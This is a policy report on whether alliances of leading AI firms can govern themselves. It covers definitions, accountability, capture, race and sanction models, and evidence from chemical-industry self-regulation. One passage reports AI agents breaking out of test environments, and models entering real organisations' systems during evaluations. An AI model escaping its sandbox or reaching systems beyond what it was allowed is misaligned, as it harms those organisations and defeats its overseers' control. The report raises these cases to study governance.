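# Alliances of Leading AI Firms as a Form of Governance

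## What an alliance of AI firms is and what it would govern

An alliance of AI firms is a standing arrangement in which companies that compete to build the most capable AI systems set rules for one another, or check whether the others keep them. Such arrangements go back to 2016, when Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners also include civil-society groups and academic bodies. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a common standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The same month, more than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration calling for binding government oversight of the most capable models to replace corporate self-regulation, according to the same newspaper's *Minimum safety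 standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*.

Several other positions lie between these two, and people tend to use the same few words for all of them.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The definition moves with the technology, and attempts to make it precise differ. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, defined frontier models as large-scale models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". On a literal reading, no model already on the market qualifies. The Australian government, which announced in November 2026 that it would legislate for frontier AI companies, refers to "the most sophisticated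 models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a note by the law firm Piper Alderman, points out that the government has not yet said where the threshold lies.

Computing power is a firmer marker. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes tying legal duties to the amount of computation used to train a model. It argues that the burden on industry would be small, because only a few companies can carry out training runs large enough to trigger these duties, and only once or twice a year. Having so few companies also makes an alliance conceivable, since agreement is easier among a handful of firms than among a thousand.

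The choice of definition determines which firms have to follow the rules. Citing a report by the American outlet The Information, the Chinese journalist 李 writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the standards authority being prepared will probably leave Meta and many open-source developers out of its first round of assessments. Its standards could apply to them later if their models prove capable enough, as measured by benchmarks the authority itself would write.

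### What "alliance" means, and what it leaves out

Management researchers already use a similar term, "social alliances". *Social alliances* (Berger, Cunningham and Drumwright, 2004) examined 11 partnerships involving 26 organisations and described such alliances as "long-term, collaborative efforts between companies and nonprofits" that serve strategic aims of both sides. A supermarket chain that works for years with a food bank would be a simple case. The two partners do not compete, and neither writes rules for the other. In this report, by contrast, an alliance is a group of rival AI firms that have come together to govern each other's conduct. It may also give seats to nonprofits, but it does not need them to count as an alliance.

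An alliance also differs from a joint pledge, which several firms sign once and which nobody may be left to check. There have been many such pledges lately. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others signed an open letter on cyber threats (Sabin, 2026, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*), titled "A call for collective action on cyber defense" (Washenko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter*). In December, eight companies jointly backed a US government call to move to stronger encryption, according to La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Two days later, King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI before executives from six large technology companies. These industry-backed guidelines do not aim to shape a future regulatory system,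 according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

Some cases are borderline. The White House Accord, a voluntary text from September 2026, began as a pledge, but US officials have since met with the companies that signed it to agree on deadlines for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

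### The range, from one firm to a statute

Single-firm governance, in which a company restrains itself through its own rules, boards and safety policies, is at one end of the range. Meta prefers this approach. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and the company holds that each firm should answer for the safety of its own products. The usual complaint is that this approach is circular. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) says in a review of voluntary commitments that the labs define what safety means, evaluate whether they meet their own standards and then interpret the results.

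In a firms-only alliance, rivals do this for each other, and only companies hold votes. The Frontier Model Forum is the current example. A mixed alliance adds civil society, academics or officials, as the Partnership on AI does. The AI Global Alliance is broader still. The World Economic Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance* lists more than 500 organisations from industry, government, academia and civil society. The alliance's published timeline consists mostly of reports, playbooks and meetings, so it is an alliance in the sense used here only if a playbook counts as a rule.

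A self-regulatory organisation goes further. It is a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under the supervision of a public agency. The model usually cited in this debate is the US Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, made the comparison in July 2026 when he proposed a standards body with US government backing, as ETV Bharat reports. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the labs at first wanted federal oversight. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they now plan to go ahead without it, which would create a body like FINRA but without a public supervisor.

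*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) summarizes Hadfield and Clark's proposal for "regulatory markets", in which several private regulators would compete to oversee AI developers. The government would license and audit these regulators and set the outcomes they must achieve.

Statutes are at the far end of the range. A legislature imposes duties, and a public body can enforce them against any company in its jurisdiction, whether or not the company agreed to them, which is the plainest difference from everything above. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that a self-regulatory body can bind its members but not a provider that stays out, a business that runs a model on its own machines, or somebody who modifies an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). The paper rates industry self-regulation the weakest of the four governance scenarios it compares, but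 only for self-regulation without an independent certifier. It allows that a consortium with accredited laboratories or outside auditors could score better.

Firms still help write the rules when a statute governs them. The EU's AI Act relies on technical standards and codes of practice to turn its general requirements into concrete obligations, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that industry has a substantial part in shaping both. Much of what people call binding law in this field therefore has the form of law, but its content is negotiated with industry.

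### The jobs an alliance could do

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose eleven authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, lists the functions that international bodies might perform for AI. Those under rulemaking and enforcement are setting standards, helping developers apply them, monitoring compliance through audits and certificates, and controlling inputs such as chips. States have so far kept chip controls for themselves, through export rules. An alliance of firms could attempt most of the rest, and its possible work can be divided into five jobs.

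An alliance could share information. If one lab found that its AI agents had got out of a test environment, it could tell the others what traces to look for. Something like this happened in 2026 through public disclosure, without an alliance. After OpenAI reported such a breakout, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts the episode.

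An alliance of AI firms could write standards, such as a rule defining a serious incident and how many days a developer has to report one. It could also test models before release. Testers who do not work for the developer would, for example, try to make a new model plan a cyberattack and compare the result with a limit the members had set in advance. The alliance could also certify auditors, as accountancy bodies do, by examining people who want to inspect AI labs and licensing those who pass. The Straits Times reported that in October 2026 Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, asked for certified independent auditors and for testing standards like those of accounting.

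An alliance's remaining job is to punish members that break its rules. FINRA can fine a brokerage or expel it, and expulsion is ruinous because US law requires almost every brokerage that deals with the public to be a member. An AI alliance could publish a finding against a member, suspend its vote or expel it. But an expelled lab could keep training models unless some law or customer made membership a condition of doing business.

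### Accountability and capture

People on all sides of this debate promise accountability, but nobody can check that promise unless the word has a strict meaning. In 2007 Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". By the definition in his *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an actor is accountable to a forum if it must account for what it has done, the forum can question it and judge its answers, and it may face consequences.

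Suppose an AI developer reports an incident to a review board. The board asks why engineers overlooked the early signs, hears the answer, and decides whether the developer broke a rule. For Bovens, this is accountability if a suspension or a fine could follow, even if neither does. Without the possibility of consequences, it would be only "non-committal provision of information".

His definition is broad enough that a voluntary alliance of rival firms can meet it. The obligation can be self-imposed, as in a voluntary audit. The forum can be a body of peers, such as a professional association. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum can impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a failing and parliament then presses the minister to act.

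Two things that AI companies often offer do not count as accountability. Publishing a safety report is transparency, which Bovens treats as a precondition of accountability, since no particular forum has to read the report and question its authors. Inviting nonprofits to comment on draft rules is participation, which happens before a decision, whereas accountability concerns what somebody has already done. A mixed alliance with a dozen charities on its board may therefore hold its members no more accountable than a firms-only one.

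The same split appears in later writing. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* calls the duty to give reasons "answerability" and treats debate and consequences as further steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing about AI labs, want a named person on every consequential decision, but concede that a written record of this yields only answerability: "If the record can change nothing, the name is decoration." In their judgement, an outsider at most labs today can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. Bovens would count a damaging publication as a consequence of sorts. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want control, which they say requires somebody who can halt the system while halting it still helps.

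Capture is a separate failure, in which a rule-making body serves those it oversees rather than the public. Accountability does not protect against it. For example, an alliance could require every member to run safety tests so expensive that only four companies in the world can afford them. It could question its members and expel those who skip a test. Each member would be fully accountable to the alliance, yet the rule's main effect would be to keep newcomers out. 李 reports that some people in the industry already fear something like this from the planned authority, especially for open-source developers.

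Capture of a public agency usually means that it drifts away from its public mandate. A firms-only alliance has no public mandate to drift from, because the firms it oversees run it from the start. The main question is whether anything in its design counteracts their control.

Five questions bring both ideas down to facts that one can look up for any of these arrangements.

1. Who is admitted, and by whom? The Google announcement of 2023 asks members of the Frontier Model Forum for a "strong commitment" to safety, and such a test means little until one knows who applies it. Admission also decides which competitors the rules can shut out.
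2. Who votes? A seat on an advisory panel lets an outsider speak. A vote lets the outsider block something.
3. Who pays? A body that lives on its members' fees has a reason to keep the largest of them content.
4. What must be disclosed, and to whom? The second half of the question identifies the forum, if there is one.
5. What happens to a member that breaks a rule? If the answer is "nothing", the arrangement does not amount to accountability in Bovens's sense.

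The main AI alliances and joint pledges since 2016 are these:

| Date | Alliance or pledge | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Partnership on AI | Founders: Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft |
| June 2023 | AI Global Alliance | Run by the World Economic Forum; now more than 500 organisations |
| July 2023 | Voluntary commitments to the White House | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
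| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Founders: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul summit | 16 companies at launch |
| 27 August 2026 | "A call for collective action on cyber defense" (open letter) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others, per Sabin |
| September 2026 | Standards Authority for Frontier AI (plan reported) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, per The Information |
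| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX, per CNA |
| 2 December 2026 | Joint statement on post-quantum encryption | Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, per La Nación |
| 4 December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles for AI | At the launch: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, per The National |

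## Why rivals would join, and when a joint rule binds them

A lab that spends six extra months testing a model bears all the losses from the delay, while the public and even its competitors share the benefit. The lab therefore has reason to want a rule that also binds its rivals, but to break that rule once they have agreed to it. Game theory, the study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, can describe both incentives concisely.

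In this example, two labs, A and B, can each do their safety work in full or cut it. The figures are invented profits in millions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B does the work in full | B cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| A does the work in full | 900, 900 | 200, 1,200 |
| A cuts it | 1,200, 200 | 600, 600 |

If B is careful, A earns 1,200 by cutting and 900 by not cutting. If B cuts, A earns 600 by cutting and 200 by not cutting. So A cuts whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and each earns 600 when they could have earned 900. An alliance that kept both firms careful would earn each of them 300 more.

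Rivals have reason to agree on a joint rule only if both do better when both are careful. In the race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), careful work pays 1.0 a round against a careful rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while unsafe work pays 2.4 and 2.0. Unsafe work pays more whatever the rival does, as in the table above, but two unsafe companies also earn more per round than two careful ones. On those payoffs alone, they have no reason to agree to a joint rule. Their only reason for restraint is the risk of a setback, which builds up with every unsafe round. Whether real labs could gain from a joint rule likewise depends on how much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on the company that made it.

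### How far a race pushes safety down

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity, from 0 (the team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

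Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. With n teams in the race, it wins one time in n, so the extra risk lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en). If that number exceeds 1, the team chooses total safety. With μ = 1, full enmity and two teams, each chooses s = ½, and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, four in five do. With two teams and half the enmity, the formula gives total safety.

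In this model, an alliance helps if it reduces enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing so by merging teams, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. Sharing information is riskier. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the disaster rate for two teams in the example rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite view of secrecy. Their two firms continually choose how fast to develop, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so cheating becomes more tempting. Both results can be right because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot react to what they learn, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other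 and adjust. An alliance is a standing arrangement, so it is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's setting, though a forum where labs only compare progress would be closer to Armstrong's.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms may restrain themselves without any government. When the danger is low, only racing is an equilibrium, meaning a pattern that neither firm gains by abandoning alone. When the danger is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. An alliance could be most useful in that middle range, where it would only need to convince each lab that the others will hold back.

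In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, turn expectations of this kind into a condition for being careful. Let p be the probability a lab assigns to its rival being careful. Being careful is rational if p times the payoff from mutual care, plus (1 − p) times the payoff from being careful alone, exceeds the corresponding sum for cutting corners. So labs cooperate more readily when they trust each other more, benefit more from mutual care, lose less by being the only careful lab, gain less by exploiting a careful rival, and lose more if both cut corners. In the table above, cutting corners has the higher expected payoff at every value of p, so trust can't make care rational unless something changes the payoffs first.

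Askell and colleagues assume that coming first brings at least a moderate advantage, but admit this may be false because latecomers often learn from a pioneer's mistakes. They also assume that companies care only about profit, which they call a worst case and do not believe. They note that drug companies face pressure to reach the market quickly but don't race to the bottom on safety, most plausibly because regulation, liability and customers already penalize them for failures. A liability law that reduced the profit from cutting safety by more than $400 million would change the outcome in the table without any alliance.

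### When a sanction is large enough

An alliance that cannot rewrite liability law has to change the payoffs by punishing its members. A lab that keeps the rule while its rival keeps it earns 900. A lab that breaks it earns 1,200, minus a sanction F that it suffers with probability p, where p now stands for the chance of detection. It complies if 900 > 1,200 − pF. With G for the gain from the breach, the general condition is:

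p × F > G

The economist Gary Becker used the same reasoning about crime in 1968. If a breach is worth $300 million, as in the invented table, and the alliance catches one breach in five, the sanction must exceed $1.5 billion to deter it.

A one-in-five chance of catching a breach is not an especially pessimistic guess. *Who's Driving?* (Young 2025) assumes that an audit of a cheating lab detects the breach 80% of the time, a figure not based on any measurement. If the alliance audited each lab one time in four, it would catch 0.25 × 0.8 of breaches, or one in five. If it audited every lab every time, a sanction of just over $375 million would be enough to deter cheating.

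The threshold falls if the alliance can also take away the gain, for instance by making the lab withdraw the model. The lab then profits only if it isn't caught, which happens in four cases out of five, so the sanction needs to exceed $1.2 billion. A lab that suspects its rival of cheating needs a larger deterrent. Being the only careful lab costs $400 million in the table, so if a lab is sure its rival is cheating, only a sanction above $2 billion would deter it from doing the same. Below $2 billion, compliance can depend on trust. At $1.75 billion, for example, a lab complies only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to comply.

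Expulsion could cost a lab $1.5 billion only if membership were worth that much, which at a discount rate of 10% means about $150 million a year forever. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, reports that members of the Frontier Model Forum share a fund for independent safety research and voluntarily exchange information, though few details of the exchange are public. Losing these benefits seems unlikely to cost a large lab anything close to $1.5 billion.

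Customers could make expulsion cost that much if banks, hospitals and government departments bought only from members. A lab that has $20 billion in annual sales and keeps half of each sale as profit would lose $1.5 billion in profit if expulsion drove away 15% of its sales, or $3 billion. A statute could have the same effect by making membership a condition of trading, as US law does for brokers.

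Young imagines a harsher penalty. Members of a consortium would pool their models' trained parameters, and a lab that broke the rules would lose access to the pool within 72 hours of a verified breach. Losing access would immediately hurt a lab that relied on its rivals' work. But the threat would be effective only after rivals had shared their most valuable property with one another.

The other members also might not go through with an expulsion. An alliance of three equal contributors that expels one loses a third of its income and its view into that lab's work. A lab considering a breach may foresee this and conclude that the $1.5 billion sanction would not be enforced.

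Labs that deal with each other year after year can also punish a breach by going back to cutting corners themselves. Under the standard condition Young borrows, cooperation lasts if the weight a lab gives to the next period's profit is at least the gain from cheating divided by the difference between the cheat's profit and the profit once everyone cuts corners. With the table's figures that is 300/600, so a lab must value next year's dollar at 50 cents or more. The formula holds only if everyone sees a breach at once, but the audits in Young's model miss 20% of the breaches they examine. If labs notice only one breach in five, the required weight rises to about 83 cents. This punishment also exposes the public to more unsafe work.

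Catching cheats also costs money. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. It finds that the pause can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheat needs less and less time to reach the frontier at which development was paused, and the other side has less time to respond. In Gan's illustrative example, the pause can hold until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. Labs that agreed to hold back a capability would probably face the same problem, although Gan's figures are for countries.

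A joint rule can fail to achieve its aim even if every lab obeys it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that race for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Requiring every lab to raise its safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power leads them to raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, but it falls to about 4% if the labs also have a common limit on research. Gan concludes that the White House Accord, which has no penalties and no limit on speed, would not slow the race.

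### What a club has to offer, and whom it attracts

An alliance can fine or expel only companies that have joined it. *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), by Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, treats a voluntary programme as a club. Members accept costs that the law does not impose, and in return get something outsiders cannot have, chiefly the club's good reputation. A buyer who cannot inspect a factory can still check whether it belongs to the club. A hospital that wants to buy an AI system but cannot test it could likewise check whether the developer is a member.

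Buyers learn little from a club's badge if the entry standard is lax, but few firms will join if the standard is very strict. Monitoring determines whether members keep to the standard after joining. Potoski and Prakash look for independent audits, publication of the audit results and sanctions by the club, and they expect the most shirking where all three are missing.

Weak monitoring changes which firms join, as well as letting members fall short of the standard. Suppose, again with invented figures, that meeting the standard would cost a careful lab $20 million, because it already does most of the work, and a careless lab $200 million. The badge is worth $50 million to the careful lab and $80 million to the careless one, which has more to hide. With strict audits, only the careful lab joins. Without audits, the careless lab also joins, spends nothing on the standard and gets a badge worth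 $80 million. Once buyers notice, the badge loses value, and the careful lab leaves when the badge is worth less to it than the $20 million it spends. Economists call this adverse selection, and they usually test it on the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

Young's consortium has a different kind of entry standard. Full members would need perhaps 20% of the computing capacity of the leading labs and 80% of the best performance on standard tests. They would also take on duties, such as registering training plans in advance, but they would qualify by size and skill. That is a sensible way to choose partners for pooling technology, though a buyer could not tell from membership which labs are careful.

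### One capable lab outside

Economists consider such a coalition stable if no member gains by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider gains by joining (external stability). *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) applies these tests to climate agreements. According to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), the tests come from 1983 work on price cartels, and stable coalitions tend to be small because of free riding.

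A lab may leave a joint rule even when every lab gains from it. In an example with invented figures, four labs consider a rule that costs each member $100 million a year. Each lab that follows the rule brings every lab, member or not, a benefit of $40 million through fewer scandals and less risk of a shared disaster. If all four join, each gains 160 − 100 = $60 million. But a lab that leaves still gets the $120 million benefit from the other three and pays nothing, so it is better off leaving.

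The remaining three each gain 120 − 100 = $20 million. If one of them left too, the rule would bring the last two only $80 million each, less than its $100 million cost, and they would drop it. The lab that left would then gain nothing, so it stays. The alliance is therefore stable with three members, and the fourth lab gains $120 million, six times as much as any member.

A capable outsider competes with the members as well as benefiting from what they pay for. If it can release models sooner than members that stop to test, and takes $30 million a year in business from each, each member's $20 million gain from joining becomes a $10 million loss, and all three abandon the rule. The alliance would have survived an outsider too weak to win those customers, so the absence of one strong lab, such as Meta, could matter more than the absence of fifty small ones.

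In Gan's model of racing labs, if one of three equal labs gets a year ahead of the other two, its chance of winning rises from one third to 55%. Because a lead is worth so much, restraint by one lab alone does little. If a single lab cuts its research to the level that would be best for all three together, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the improvement that a rule binding all three would bring.

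### Whom the rule serves

A rule that binds every member can still be a bad rule. George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because each company has much more at stake than each customer. If a rule transfers $1 billion from 100 million customers to four companies, each company gains $250 million and each customer loses $10. Each company will hire lawyers to secure the rule, while hardly any customers will write a letter to oppose it. Stigler was writing about public agencies, and especially their power to keep new companies out of an industry. In an alliance made up only of firms, the companies don't need to lobby because they write the rules themselves.

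*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a company might welcome a rule that costs it money. The company gains if the rule hurts its competitors more, because they then raise prices or sell less, which lets it charge more or take their customers. Suppose compulsory safety tests cost $50 million per model. That is 0.5% of annual sales for a lab that sells $10 billion a year, and half of annual sales for one that sells $100 million. If the small lab gives up and the large one can then raise its prices by 1% without losing business, the large lab spends $50 million and earns an extra $100 million. Unlike in a price war, the large lab doesn't have to lose money first, and the strategy works even if the small lab survives with higher costs.

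The same standard can catch dangerous models and shut out competitors, so it is hard to tell from a rule's text whether today's leading labs are, as accused, using it to protect their position. The burden the rule places on companies is more telling, specifically whether duties depend on what a model can do and whether a small company can afford to have its model tested.

### A third party at the table

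Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite addressed regulatory capture in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They observed that the conditions that let a regulator and a firm cooperate, such as repeated dealings and discretion, also let them collude. Rotating inspectors or limiting their discretion would reduce both collusion and useful cooperation. They instead proposed "tripartism", which gives a public-interest group access to all the information the regulator has, a seat at negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court.

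The three powers depend on each other. A group that has a seat but sees only summaries cannot tell a fair bargain from a lenient one, and even with full data, it can only complain if it has no power to act. In an alliance of AI firms, the equivalent powers would be a vote, access to full test results and incident records, and the right to open a case against a member even if the other members would rather not.

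Such a group would also make breaches easier to deter. If its access doubled the chance of detecting a breach from one in five to two in five, the sanction needed in the earlier example would fall from $1.5 billion to $750 million. Its threat to seek a large member's expulsion would be more credible if it did not depend on members' fees, because it would lose no income when that member left.

One objection is that the firms can also capture the group. A lab with $300 million at stake can outspend a charity whose whole budget is $5 million, and it could gain influence without bribery, through research grants, early access to models and the prospect of a job. Few people outside the labs understand frontier models well enough to judge a test result, and many of those who do have worked for a lab or hope to.

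Ayres and Braithwaite anticipated this and proposed that the role of guardian be contestable, so that a group that becomes lenient can lose it to a rival. That makes capture harder, because a firm would also have to win over every plausible successor. It does not help much if the firms choose the guardian. Ayres and Braithwaite also assumed that a public agency would take part and that the citizens' group would watch it. In an alliance without a public supervisor, the group would be the only party that does not compete in the same market, and it would have to do the agency's job as well as its own.

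### How far the models reach

None of these models uses real labs' accounts. Gan takes the 75% risk of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets how much the commercial prize depends on speed so that racing labs devote half their computing power to research. The finding that the prize drives the race therefore follows largely from these assumptions. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the share of the extra danger that Gan attributes to the contest falls from 65% to 44% on average. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of the race, the two players are identical, and safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate whatever they spend on it. Real labs differ in money, skill and caution, and those differences determine who stays outside an alliance.

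Evidence on how people behave in such a race is thin, and some of it casts doubt on the deterrence condition. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a two-player race. Unsafe moves were faster but raised the player's own risk of a setback. Contrary to the study's advance prediction, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people played unsafe. A later exploratory analysis found that players tended to choose unsafe moves after their opponent had done so, or when they were behind. If companies behaved this way, a larger fine would deter them less than the formula suggests, and seeing rivals comply would influence them more. But the players were individuals in a short game, without boards, lawyers or investors, and a company facing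 a $1.5 billion penalty would presumably weigh it against the gain from breaking the rule.

The arithmetic is still useful for comparing arrangements, but it does not apply to unintended breaches. Askell and colleagues note that a company can break an agreement without meaning to because it fails to foresee the consequences of doing too little safety work. A lab that does not know it is in breach does not weigh the sanction, so only monitoring matters in that case.

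## What earlier industries' self-regulation achieved

In theory, a club that doesn't audit its members attracts careless firms. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from the US chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt.

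The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. Each member had to have a programme for reducing waste but decided how much to reduce and how, so saving paper in the office could count. Each company assessed its own progress every year in a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender, but it expelled nobody in the programme's first decade.

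### Why members polluted more but may have had fewer accidents

US law requires large plants to report their toxic releases, so researchers could compare members of the programme with non-members. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) did this for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms, using data from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to the programme, as the theory of adverse selection predicts. Large firms and well-known firms were also more likely to belong, presumably because they had more reputation to lose.

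Members also improved more slowly. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members sped up by less than 2 points. The gap in relative performance was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. They are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it did not make members improve faster than non-members.

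A comparison like this can mislead because companies choose whether to join. If the companies that join are those that find pollution hardest to reduce, the programme will look ineffective even if it works. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for factors that influence a company's decision to join but do not directly affect emissions at the plant they were measuring. Their early draft gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, but that pressure does not directly affect Dow's emissions in Louisiana. The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not make it much cheaper to clean up in Louisiana.

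A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside it. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to about four years of reductions.

The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. It counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

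That estimate is less solid than it sounds. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. The 69% reduction is relative to the rate the model predicts members would have had outside the programme, and the main effect is significant only at the 10% level. When the economists instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Adding that to the members' actual rate gives a baseline of 2.25, so the fall would be roughly 30%. The effect on fatal accidents was not statistically significant.

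If both findings hold, the most likely explanation is that companies profit from preventing accidents but often not from cutting pollution. A company with fewer accidents saves on liability and insurance, and its workers have their own reasons to cooperate. Much of the improvement comes from managers' attention, which the programme encouraged by making chief executives sign reports and face their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals in the data, so a company might gain nothing by cutting them. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran conclude that self-regulation works best as a complement to regulation, because the law determines which of a programme's goals are worth spending a company's money on.

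Some AI safety work also benefits the developer that does it, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft. Holding back a profitable model for more tests is more like buying pollution equipment, because the firm bears the cost while much of the benefit goes to others. An alliance without sanctions would probably do more to improve security than to encourage restraint, and it might look successful if people measured only security.

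### What outside certification changed

Critics blamed the programme's weak results on the lack of outside checks. In 1992 a consumer group, the Public Interest Research Group, phoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced peer reviews in 1996, but when the group repeated the test two years later, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to provide the information. From 2005, members had to be certified by an independent auditor every three years. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes both tests and this reform.

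The certificates made no measurable difference to pollution or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 member and non-member plants before and after the change, from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no such effect on accidents in a sample of 1,136 plants over the same period. Membership itself seems to have stopped improving safety by then. When Li and colleagues applied a method similar to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's to 1995–2010, members no longer had significantly fewer accidents, either because the early gains had faded or because the rest of the industry had caught up.

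One possible reason is that the auditors certified management systems. A plant can have excellent procedures for setting goals and reviewing progress but still set modest goals. But Li and colleagues cite research in which plants that outside auditors certified to the international environmental standard ISO 14001 did improve. An AI alliance that licensed auditors would therefore have to decide whether the auditors check a lab's paperwork or what its models do.

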